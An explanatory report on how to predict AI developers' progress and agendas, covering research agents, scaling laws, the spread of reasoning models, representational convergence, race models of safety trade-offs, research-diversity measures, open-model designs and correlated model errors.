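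A more extreme possibility is that a handful of people discover a method so efficient that they reach superhuman AI on modest hardware, with almost no warning. Sceptics reply that an AI needs feedback to learn. A chess program can get feedback by playing against itself, but most useful work requires data from the world. Collecting that data takes time and money, and would make the project hard to hide. People who take the scenario seriously answer that a fast enough AI could learn a great deal only by reading and running code. Nobody has demonstrated a method that efficient, so it is better to treat the possibility as a separate risk than to add it to a count of teams.

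### AI agents as a substitute for scarce researchers

A company that can't hire enough capable researchers may soon be able to rent AI agents to do some of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Monitoring long runs is one of the less visible skills that a frontier project needs, so companies may be able to rent some of that expertise before other kinds.

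But these tasks are short, and staff chose which ones to hand over. If a project needed five of them in a row and each had an independent 46% chance of success, the agents would finish the project unaided about 2% of the time. The agents still need someone who can notice and correct mistakes.

Anthropic gave a broader estimate in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the trend is more informative than the exact level. If Claude's share took no staff time, the same staff could do about 35% more work (1 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 1.35). Supervision takes time, so the real gain from that share would be smaller.

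Agents are also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75% accuracy fell much faster than average, from about 30 cents in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. Over 250 working days, that would be $600,000 per researcher, or $60 million a year for a team of 100. If the price of the same work fell 13-fold in a year, the team's annual bill would drop to about $4.6 million. A newcomer could then afford the help that OpenAI's researchers have now, although OpenAI would presumably be using something better by then.

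The leading labs keep most of the advantage for this reason. They can use their strongest models before releasing them, and may never release some of them. Each generation can also help make the next. For example, *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) explains that SpaceXAI (called xAI until July) used Grok 4.5 to regenerate the worked examples for training Grok 4.6. A newcomer has no earlier model of its own to use this way. It can download someone else's, but on very long tasks, the best open-weight model Amazon compared, Ergo, scored less than a third as high as Fable 5.2.

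Agents also do little to relieve a shortage of chips. They may help a lab choose better experiments, but they don't let it run more of them at once, and they use compute themselves. As research labour gets cheaper, access to compute could therefore have more influence on who wins the race than it does now, which would help the companies that already have the most compute.

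## Predicting a competitor from the methods open to it

If the leading labs differ mainly in how much compute they have, an outsider might be able to work out what each will do next. The argument goes like this:

1. Strong AI will come from a well-defined class of algorithms. The current candidate is large neural networks that learn from a great deal of data and then improve through reinforcement learning.
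2. Every capable team knows this class.
3. Within the class, some choices clearly pay better than others, and competent teams will tend to make them.
4. Someone who knows the class and a team's resources can therefore foresee what the team will try and roughly when it will succeed.

David Luan made parts of this argument in *DeepSeek’s Significance, What’s Next for Agents & Lessons from OpenAI* (2025), an episode of Unsupervised Learning, an investment firm's podcast. He recalled that around 2020, he and a few colleagues thought a model trained only to predict the next token was penalized for discovering anything new, because new knowledge isn't in its training data. They thought reinforcement learning could make discoveries, but a system that started with no knowledge would take far too long to rediscover human language. So they expected labs to combine the two, and the labs later did. Luan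 had also assumed that a lead in one kind of AI would help a lab win the next, but he said he had seen very little of that because "people are all trying relatively similar ideas."

Luan said this five months after OpenAI released a model of the kind he described. A forecast dated before the release would be better evidence, although he says he made the same case publicly years earlier.

The weakest claim is probably that every team knows the class of methods. *Conversation with an AI Researcher*, a post on Jeff Kaufman's blog, compares an unnamed researcher's views with those of Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Kaufman thought they differed mainly on what fraction of the best research directions anyone is pursuing. If the fraction is high, a rival's next success will probably come from a direction every team already knows about, but if it's low, the success may come from one that nobody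 else thought worth trying.

A forecaster can predict what a team will do next by listing the methods it could try, estimating the benefit and cost of each, and ruling out those the team can't afford. The forecaster then writes down a probability and a date for each remaining option, so that other people can score the predictions.

### Scaling laws

The argument works best for pre-training, because a short formula relates a model's size and data to how well it predicts text:

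L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and endless data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the added loss from having a finite model and finite data.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to more than 400 models at DeepMind. They then trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. With their constants, the formula gives

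L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 × 10⁹)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

A loss of 1.94 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between seven equally likely tokens.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, reconstructed the data from one of the original paper's charts and found that these constants fitted it poorly. The table compares the two sets of constants. Its last column covers a rival that makes both the model and the data ten times larger, which takes about 100 times as much compute.

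| | E | A | α | B | β | Loss for Chinchilla | Loss with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Corrected, 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The two versions give nearly the same prediction for Chinchilla itself. But the predicted gain from 100 times the compute, which someone forecasting a richer rival wants to know, is about 40% larger with the original constants than with the corrected ones.

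Scaling laws also helped to predict what labs would build. OpenAI's 2020 scaling law implied that a lab with more compute should spend most of it on a bigger model. Labs did that, and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher and performed better at a quarter of the size, and other labs then moved towards smaller models trained on more data. Someone who assumed that labs would follow the latest published law would have predicted both choices correctly, even though the 2020 law was wrong.

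That assumption later became less reliable. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. Small models are cheaper to run for customers, so Meta had a good reason to depart from the ratio that gives the lowest loss for the training budget.

A lab can apply the formula to its own plans much more easily than to a rival's. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. But when it published the result in 2023, it withheld the model's size and the details of its data and compute, so outsiders had no N or D to put into the formula.

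Even with those numbers, the loss only partly predicts what a model can do. Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Patel in 2023 that prediction accuracy and reasoning ability are linked in a complicated way. He added that researchers might find other things that gave "more reasoning per unit effort".

DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a model that had finished pre-training. The model's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71%. The formula gives the same loss before and after, because the number of parameters (N) and the amount of pre-training data (D) hadn't changed. It also has no term for how long a model reasons before it answers, which can make a large difference to the result.

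Forecasters have no equally simple law for reinforcement learning. In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel he had heard that labs were using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. Each lab chooses which tasks to reward, so an outsider who knew a lab's entire compute budget still couldn't tell whether its models were about to improve most at law, chemistry or programming.

### How reasoning models spread

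Reasoning models are a good test of the argument because the leading labs all adopted them within a short time. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a long series of steps before answering. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. The table lists the first roughly comparable model from six other developers.

| Developer | Model | Released | Days after o1-preview |
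|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| Moonshot | Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

Calling the models "comparable" is generous in some cases. The early models from DeepSeek and Alibaba were previews that did best at mathematics and code, and DeepSeek released the full R1 on the same day that Kimi k1.5 came out.

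Much of the relevant information was public before any of these followers released a model. In 2022, Google researchers showed that models do better when they write out intermediate steps. That same year, a group at Stanford and Google trained a model on only the explanations it had written that led to correct answers. In 2023, OpenAI published work on rewarding each correct step in a mathematical solution. DeepSeek described its own reinforcement-learning method, and tried it on mathematics, seven months before o1-preview. When OpenAI announced o1, it said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, and it published charts showing that scores rose with more training and more time to think. But it kept the training recipe secret and hid most of the model's reasoning from users.

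Rivals therefore had to work out the method, and their reports suggest that at least two did so largely on their own. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on a search through possible next steps, as game-playing programs do, or on a second model that scored each step. DeepSeek tried both ideas and reported that neither worked well enough. Moonshot's report, published the same day as DeepSeek's, described strong results without either. Both teams found that it was enough to let the model write at length and reward it mainly for correct final answers.

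DeepSeek may not have worked wholly independently of OpenAI. Jacob Efron, who interviewed Luan for Unsupervised Learning, said that part of DeepSeek's base model seemed to have learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. When *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI but accepted that the web pages in their training data included some text written by AI. It's also unclear how much xAI and Anthropic discovered on their own. DeepSeek had published its recipe about a month before their models came out, but both had probably started earlier, because a month is very little time to build such a model from scratch.

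Luan saw R1 as part of a regular pattern in which researchers first learn to make a system smarter and then learn to make it cheaper. A forecaster who accepted that pattern in September 2024 could have expected other teams to follow and the price to fall.

Suppose this forecaster had said on the day of o1's release that each of the six followers, and Meta, had a 70% chance of releasing a reasoning model within six months. Six of the seven did. The Brier score, the usual measure of such forecasts, is the average squared error, which here is (6 × 0.3² + 0.7²)/7 ≈ 0.15. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The score depends on which developers are included. Adding Mistral, which didn't release its first reasoning model until June 2025, would worsen it to 0.19.

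Predicting which lab would go first would have been much harder. Efron suggested that the breakthrough could have come from any of them. Luan partly agreed, but thought that a lab leading in one generation of models was more likely, though not certain, to lead in the next.

Patel suggested to Sutskever in 2025 that once one company had the right approach, the others would learn how to do it from its product. Sutskever thought they would learn only that something different was possible, but that even this would be useful. It can change what a rival does. Suppose a method costs $100 million to develop, would be worth $400 million, and seems to have a 20% chance of working. The expected return is $80 million, less than the cost, so a lab leaves it alone. If a competitor then succeeds with something similar, the lab might raise its estimate to only 60%, because it could still fail to find the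 method. But the expected return is now $240 million, so the project is worth starting.

Rivals learned more than this from o1, because OpenAI had named the general method. A lab that released a surprising model and said nothing about it would probably keep its lead longer. In 2023, Sutskever predicted to Patel that promising directions would take longer to spread because labs were publishing less. He expected the labs' work to converge in the near term, diverge on longer-term projects, and converge again once one of those projects succeeded.

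### Do models converge because they learn the same reality?

Luan has a more ambitious explanation for why labs end up with similar models. He told Heath in August 2025 that each model's training data captures only slices of the world, such as a video of somebody walking in the woods. All of those slices come from the same reality, so models that train on more and more of them should develop the same picture of it. He thought this was already happening and partly explained why the leading models had become so similar in ability.

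The idea comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). A model turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a list of numbers called a representation. The numbers mean little outside that model, so the researchers compared which inputs each model treats as similar. They took pictures with captions and found each picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. If three of the ten nearest are the same in both models, the score for that picture is 0.3.

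Better language models represented data more like vision models did, even though some of the models were trained only on text and others only on images. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks also had more similar representations. Huh and colleagues offer three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, large models are more likely to find the best representation, and neural networks tend toward simple solutions.

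They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. One common kind of model learns which things occur together. It ends up measuring the similarity of two things, a and b, as

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose cups and saucers each appear in 5% of scenes and appear together in 1%. By chance they would appear together in 0.25%, so they appear together 4 times as often as they would by chance, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 1.39. A model would get the same number from photographs as from written descriptions.

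Real captions leave things out, and some statements have no picture. Huh and colleagues also measured low agreement between vision and language models, at most 0.16 out of 1. That is still well above chance, since two unrelated models would score 0.01 on average with ten neighbours among 1,001 pictures.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. Many measures of overall similarity give higher scores to models that represent each item with a longer list of numbers, even when the models have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers allow 576 comparisons, while two with 80 layers allow 6,400, so the larger pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.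 To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and measured how high the scores still went. After this correction, most of the growth in overall similarity disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were.

Similar representations may not lead to similar reasoning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems to 16 language models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between models averaged 0.875 in the layers before a model had settled on an answer and 0.274 in the layers after. Except in mathematics, models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong than on problems that most got right. Models with random parameters resembled each other more (0.864) than trained models did (0.612),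 so much of the similarity may come from the models' shared design rather than from learning about the world.

Their measure is one of those that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable, so the exact levels don't mean much. The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is harder to dismiss because it occurs within the same models. Some of the drop could arise simply because the last layers prepare the next token and different developers divide text into tokens differently. The models were also fairly small and came from 2025 or earlier.

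*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose part of a model becomes active for cows, and also for horses on dark nights. It might represent cows and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "cow or horse in the dark". Even if two models agreed on every picture, we still wouldn't know which description is right, so their agreement can't prove that both have found the real structure of the world.

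Sutskever gave Patel a simpler explanation: pre-trained models are alike because companies train them on the same data, and differences emerge in reinforcement learning, where companies make different choices. His explanation and Luan's lead to different predictions. If models are alike because they reflect the same reality, they should keep converging as they improve, whatever data each company uses. They should grow apart as companies do more training of their own if the cause is shared data. Huh and colleagues themselves mention other possible causes, including researchers' shared habits and the hardware everyone uses.

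Even if Luan is right, the hypothesis mostly concerns where models end up, so it is little help in predicting what a company will do next year. Two labs could build models that represent the world in the same way, but use different methods and finish several years apart.

### Why predictions go wrong

A new class of algorithms can appear, or an old one can suddenly start working. In 2011 most computer vision researchers designed by hand the features their programs looked for. A forecast based on those methods would have missed AlexNet's victory in 2012, with an error rate of 15% against the runner-up's 26%. Neural networks and the way to train them were already decades old. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that the breakthrough was realising how much a big network could do. He thought the transformer, by contrast, had been obvious to almost nobody beforehand.

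Such surprises might not hold the field back for long. When Patel asked what would have happened if Sutskever, Geoffrey Hinton and a few other pioneers had never been born, Sutskever guessed a delay of perhaps a year, since faster processors would soon have led others to the same discovery. A forecaster might therefore be right that somebody will find a method soon without knowing which team will find it.

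Secrecy causes a different mistake. If a team already has the next method but hasn't disclosed it, rivals who judge the team by its last public model will underestimate it.

The most common mistake recently has been to get the direction right and the pace wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. In March 2025 he had named four drivers of progress that he expected to keep working through 2028: pre-training, reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of answering, and better software around agents. So far all four have. His numbers were much too low:

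| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | about 2054 | September 2026 |

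Todd traces his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a test with very low scores may be only a few steps from being solved.

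*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that actual progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised that estimate to about 75%. Shorter-term forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters expected 62% and the best model scored 82%.

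These errors matter less for predicting one competitor relative to another, because a change of pace tends to affect every lab. Suppose a forecaster expects the leader to reach some ability in December 2027 and a rival to match it five months later. If the leader gets there in January 2027, the rival's forecast date will probably be almost a year too late, but the five-month gap could still be about right. So it's safer to forecast the lag and count it from the leader's release.

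### How knowing about rivals can make a race riskier

A lab's predictions about its rivals may also change how it behaves. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of this, in which n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

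A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses the same level of safety:

s = μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1

The formula has n on the bottom, so each additional team makes all of them less careful. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(e(n − 1) + 1), again up to 1. If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses its lead over the second team divided by e, because any more caution would tempt the second team to overtake it. With μ = 2 and e = 1, these rules give the following chances of disaster:

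| What teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing how capable the teams are raises the risk here for two reasons. A team that learns it is weak must cut safety to have any chance of winning. A leader that learns a rival is close behind must also cut safety to stay ahead, and with a lead of 0.2 it would accept an 80% chance of disaster. But a leader that knows it is at least 1 ahead can be completely safe and still win.

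The results depend on the settings. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams that know only their own capabilities run a 56% risk, while two that know everything run a 42% risk, so sharing information would help in that case. Adding teams can even lower the risk slightly when they hardly mind losing. With μ = 1, e = 0.05 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 37% to 31%, because the best of five teams is usually stronger than the best of two and can spare more effort for safety.

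In the model, the number of teams is also fixed, each team chooses once, and only first place matters. Naudé and Dimitri (2020), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, let teams decide whether to enter. Every team that enters pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize, so weaker teams stay out, and they concluded that the number of competitors would probably never be very large. If they are right, the rows with many teams matter less. But they also found that prizes along the way make it more likely that somebody will succeed. AI companies already earn a great deal from models that fall short of strong AI, so more of them may find it worth continuing than if there were only a single prize.

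Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, disagree more directly with the idea that racing is always harmful. In their model, companies race over many rounds and copy whichever strategy has done best. If the race can be won soon, companies that ignore safety tend to win, and society can suffer. If winning takes a long time, then under some conditions society would gain from companies taking more risks, and a rule that forced them all to be careful would do harm. This result requires the harm from an accident to be limited, whereas Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were considering a disaster that would leave every team with nothing.

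## Measuring whether firms work on the same problems

These race models assume that every team wants the same prize. Companies can pursue that prize by working on different problems, so their agendas need a separate comparison. Two AI companies can be alike in the topics they study, the methods they use, the designs of their finished models, or how those models behave.

Firms that are similar by one measure may differ by another. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both built systems to solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. DeepMind's 2024 system wrote its proofs in a formal language that a computer could check, while OpenAI's 2025 system wrote them in ordinary language, so the companies shared a topic but not a method. Moonshot took most of the design of its Kimi K2 model from DeepSeek-V3 but trained it with a different optimizer, the rule that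 adjusts a model's parameters at each step. Models with different designs can also make the same mistake if their developers trained them on the same web pages.

### Sorting papers and scoring their diversity

Most studies of research agendas use papers, which are public and plentiful. Researchers first sort the papers by theme, often with keywords. For *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) used a program to pick out the phrases that best represented each paper, then merged variants such as "LLM" and "large language model".

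A topic model groups words that tend to occur in the same abstracts, such as "patients", "clinical" and "healthcare", and treats each group as a topic, without needing a list of keywords. Each paper then gets a mix of topics, perhaps 60% medicine and 40% image recognition. Researchers can also turn each title and abstract into a list of numbers and group the papers whose numbers are close together. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 104,482 papers from 22 conferences into more than 300 topics this way and used a language model to name them.

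The next step is to turn the topics' shares into a diversity score, usually with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i. The exponential of H, called the effective number of topics, is easier to interpret because it is the number of equally common topics that would give the same entropy. Four topics with 25% each have an entropy of about 1.39 and an effective number of 4. Four topics with shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% have an entropy of about 0.59 and an effective number of about 1.8, so that field is less varied than one split evenly between two topics.

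The Herfindahl–Hirschman index adds up the squared shares instead, which gives small topics less weight. For the uneven example it is 0.73, and dividing 1 by that gives an effective number of only 1.4. Two studies of the same papers can therefore report different levels of diversity.

Both measures ignore how different the topics are. Rao–Stirling diversity corrects for this by multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them, then adding up the results with each pair counted twice. Suppose translation and summarisation are 0.2 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, while translation and robotics are 0.9 apart. A field split evenly between translation and summarisation would score 0.1, and one split evenly between translation and robotics would score 0.45. Weitzman diversity uses only the distances, so a topic with three papers counts as much as one with 30,000.

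None of these scores shows whether two firms work on the same problems. Suppose firm A devotes 80% of its papers to language and 20% to robotics, and firm B does the reverse. Each has an effective number of about 1.65, the same as if both firms had devoted 80% to language and 20% to robotics.

Ecologists get around this when comparing the species in different habitats. They pool the habitats and divide the pool's effective number by that of a typical habitat. If firms A and B publish equally many papers, their pool is half language and half robotics, so its effective number is 2. Dividing that by 1.65, the effective number of a typical firm, gives about 1.2. For two firms, the result ranges from 1 if their agendas are identical to 2 if they have nothing in common.

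### Did AI research narrow?

The best-known evidence that AI research has become less varied comes from *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022; first version 2020), which covers papers posted up to August 2020. Klinger et al. downloaded 1.84 million papers in all sciences from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. To identify those about AI, they started with nearly 89,000 papers in four core AI categories, found the terms that were unusually common there, and added papers from other categories that used those terms heavily.

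A topic model gave them 750 topics, and they dropped 193 that were too general or too hard to interpret. They then measured diversity by how evenly papers were spread over topics, by the Rao–Stirling measure and by the Weitzman measure, calculating each with three different settings.

The first two measures rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning spread into new uses, and stalled from 2017. The Weitzman measure rose and levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different definition of AI, a different topic model, and an equal number of papers from each year. Most of these versions also showed a rise and then a stall, and some ended in a decline. This is fairly good evidence for a stall but weaker evidence that research narrowed.

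A topic's share of papers can also fall while the number of researchers working on it grows. The five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, so a topic that fell from 5% to 2% of the total would still have grown from about 122 papers to 396. For someone worried about neglected approaches, the number of people working on each one may matter more than its share.

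Companies accounted for about 10% of institutions' appearances on AI papers, ten times their share in other fields. For each measure of diversity, Klinger and colleagues drew random samples of 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without, and repeated this 30 times. The company papers were always less diverse. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems, advertising and the hardware for deep learning. Universities did relatively more on medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics.

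The difference between individual organisations is less clear. Klinger and colleagues also compared 188 organisations that had each published at least 75 AI papers, adjusting for how much each published. Companies were less diverse than other organisations in eight of the nine basic versions of the comparison, but the difference was clearly distinguishable from zero in only two. Google and Microsoft were among the narrowest organisations, along with MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, although the margins of error were wide.

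A typical company is only slightly narrower in its research topics than a typical university, but companies as a group are much narrower than universities as a group. This may be because companies choose many of the same topics. It may also be because a few big firms wrote most of the company papers, which would narrow the group even if those firms had little in common. The published scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

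Companies could also narrow the field by influencing everyone else. Papers with a company author received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for other papers. Company papers still had more than twice as many citations after adjustment for the year, the size of the collaboration and the topic. About 60% of company papers also had a university author. The ten universities that worked with companies most averaged 23.4 citations per AI paper, while those ranked below 500th averaged 10.3.

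Klinger and colleagues suspect that these ties pull leading universities towards the companies' interests. But companies may prefer to work with universities that already share those interests, and the study doesn't follow anyone before and after a collaboration.

### Newer studies of topics

In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) looked for the same influence in papers that came with code. The sample had about 9,250 papers in four areas of AI. University and other public researchers wrote about 80% of them, companies 5%, and mixed teams the rest. A larger set of papers tends to contain more topics, so Houssard repeatedly drew equal-sized samples and compared their entropy.

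In all four areas, the academic papers covered more varied topics. Papers with an industry author also combined topics in more conventional ways. Houssard measured conventionality by comparing the pairs of topics in each paper with the pairs that random reshuffling would produce. Mixed teams resembled purely industrial ones, while purely academic teams differed from both, so academics who work with companies seem to study what companies study.

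Companies worked on a narrower range of topics than academics, but their code was spread more evenly across programming languages. On a scale where 0 means that a group uses its 20 main languages equally and 1 means that it uses only one, academic projects scored 0.77 and industrial projects 0.64. Someone who looked only at code would have concluded that industry was more diverse.

More recent conference papers show how quickly research on one topic can grow. Khanbayov and Kurban found fewer than 340 papers a year with a language-model keyword up to 2022, 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Their share of all papers rose from under 4% in 2022 to 19% in 2025. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025.

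Some of the rise in language-model papers may come from a change in vocabulary. A researcher who wrote about "pre-trained models" in 2021 might now call them "large language models." The label also covers many problems, since one paper might use a language model to read medical records while another studies how to train one on fewer chips. The rise is still strong evidence that researchers are converging on one kind of tool, but weaker evidence that they are working on the same problems.

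Khanbayov and Kurban also tried to predict which topics would surge next. They set their criteria using data up to 2021 and tested them on the surges of 2023 to 2025. The criteria flagged 63% of the topics that surged. Of all the topics flagged, 27% surged, twice the rate for all topics. Their list for 2026 to 2028 includes reasoning, AI agents, and world models, which predict how an environment will change. Because most of the topics flagged in the test did not surge, the list is best used as a set of topics to watch.

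*A narrowing of AI research?* and *Towards Industrial Convergence* both compare industry with academia, so neither can show how much one company's topics overlap with another's. Xue and colleagues come closer to measuring that overlap. In their data for 2020 to 2025, Microsoft led in research on code, mathematical reasoning, running language models efficiently, and systems that look up documents before answering. Google's papers focused more on speech recognition, translation, training one model for several tasks, and training across many separate devices. On this evidence, two of the largest AI companies had clearly different specialities, at least in what they published.

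### Comparing the designs of open models

Developers of open-weight models usually publish a full description of the design, which shows what they finally built in a way that papers can't. The table uses these descriptions to compare five models.

| Model | Released | Parameters, total | Parameters used per token | Layers | Experts chosen per token | Expert that is always on | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
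| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 61 | 8 of 256 | yes | latent |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | April 2025 | 400 billion | 17 billion | 48 | 1 of 128 | yes | grouped-query |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 94 | 8 of 128 | no | grouped-query |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | July 2025 | about 1 trillion | 32 billion | 61 | 8 of 384 | yes | latent |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 36 | 4 of 128 | no | grouped-query |

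All five models are transformers that use a "mixture of experts". Some or all of their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. This greatly reduces the computation needed to run a large model. Each of the five uses about 3% to 9% of its parameters for each token.

The models differ in how many experts they have and whether one expert is always active. They also differ in attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. Storing information about every earlier token takes a lot of memory. Latent attention compresses that information, while grouped-query attention lets several parts of a layer share it. OpenAI's model saves further memory by limiting attention in every second layer to the last 128 tokens.

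Whether these designs count as similar depends on which features are compared. DeepSeek-V3 has a mixture of experts, eight experts chosen per token, one expert always on, latent attention and 61 layers. Kimi K2 shares all five of these features, Qwen3 shares two and gpt-oss shares one. If the list also includes five features that every model in the table has, such as being a transformer and starting training with next-token prediction, the scores become ten, seven and six out of ten, and gpt-oss looks more like DeepSeek-V3 than not.

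A shared design also doesn't show that two labs had the same idea. Moonshot could copy DeepSeek's design because DeepSeek had published it. A shared design can hide the fact that a company tried an alternative first. In January 2025 MiniMax released a model that used a kind of attention that needs less compute in seven of every eight layers. By October it had gone back to ordinary attention for its M2 model, because the other kind did worse on complicated reasoning.

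The comparison also leaves out the most important models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the designs of their best models secret. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, may not resemble its flagship. Open models may well be more alike than the leading closed ones, because their developers can copy one another's designs much more easily than secret ones.

### Comparing models by their mistakes

Anyone can test a model's behaviour, even if its design is secret. Good models agree mostly because they are right, so how often they give the same answer is a poor measure of how similar they are. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly must agree on at least 80%, however different they are. Researchers therefore compare models' answers to the questions that both get wrong. If each question has four options and both models choose among the three wrong ones at random, they will agree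 a third of the time on average.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports much higher agreement than that. It covers 349 models on one public leaderboard, 71 on another and 20 on a task with CVs. On one of the leaderboards, pairs of models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. Two models from Meta did so 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because Meta built one from the other.

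One model from Google and one from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the total. Neither company had publicly described any connection between the two. Agreement that close is hard to explain by similar research. One model may derive from the other, or both from a common source, but the answers alone aren't enough to tell.

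More accurate models also made more similar mistakes. Models may converge as they improve, but the similarity could also come from the questions that accurate models still get wrong. These are mainly the hardest questions, where one wrong answer may be especially plausible, and questions whose official answer is wrong. If two models both answer one of these mislabeled questions correctly, they are counted as sharing an error.

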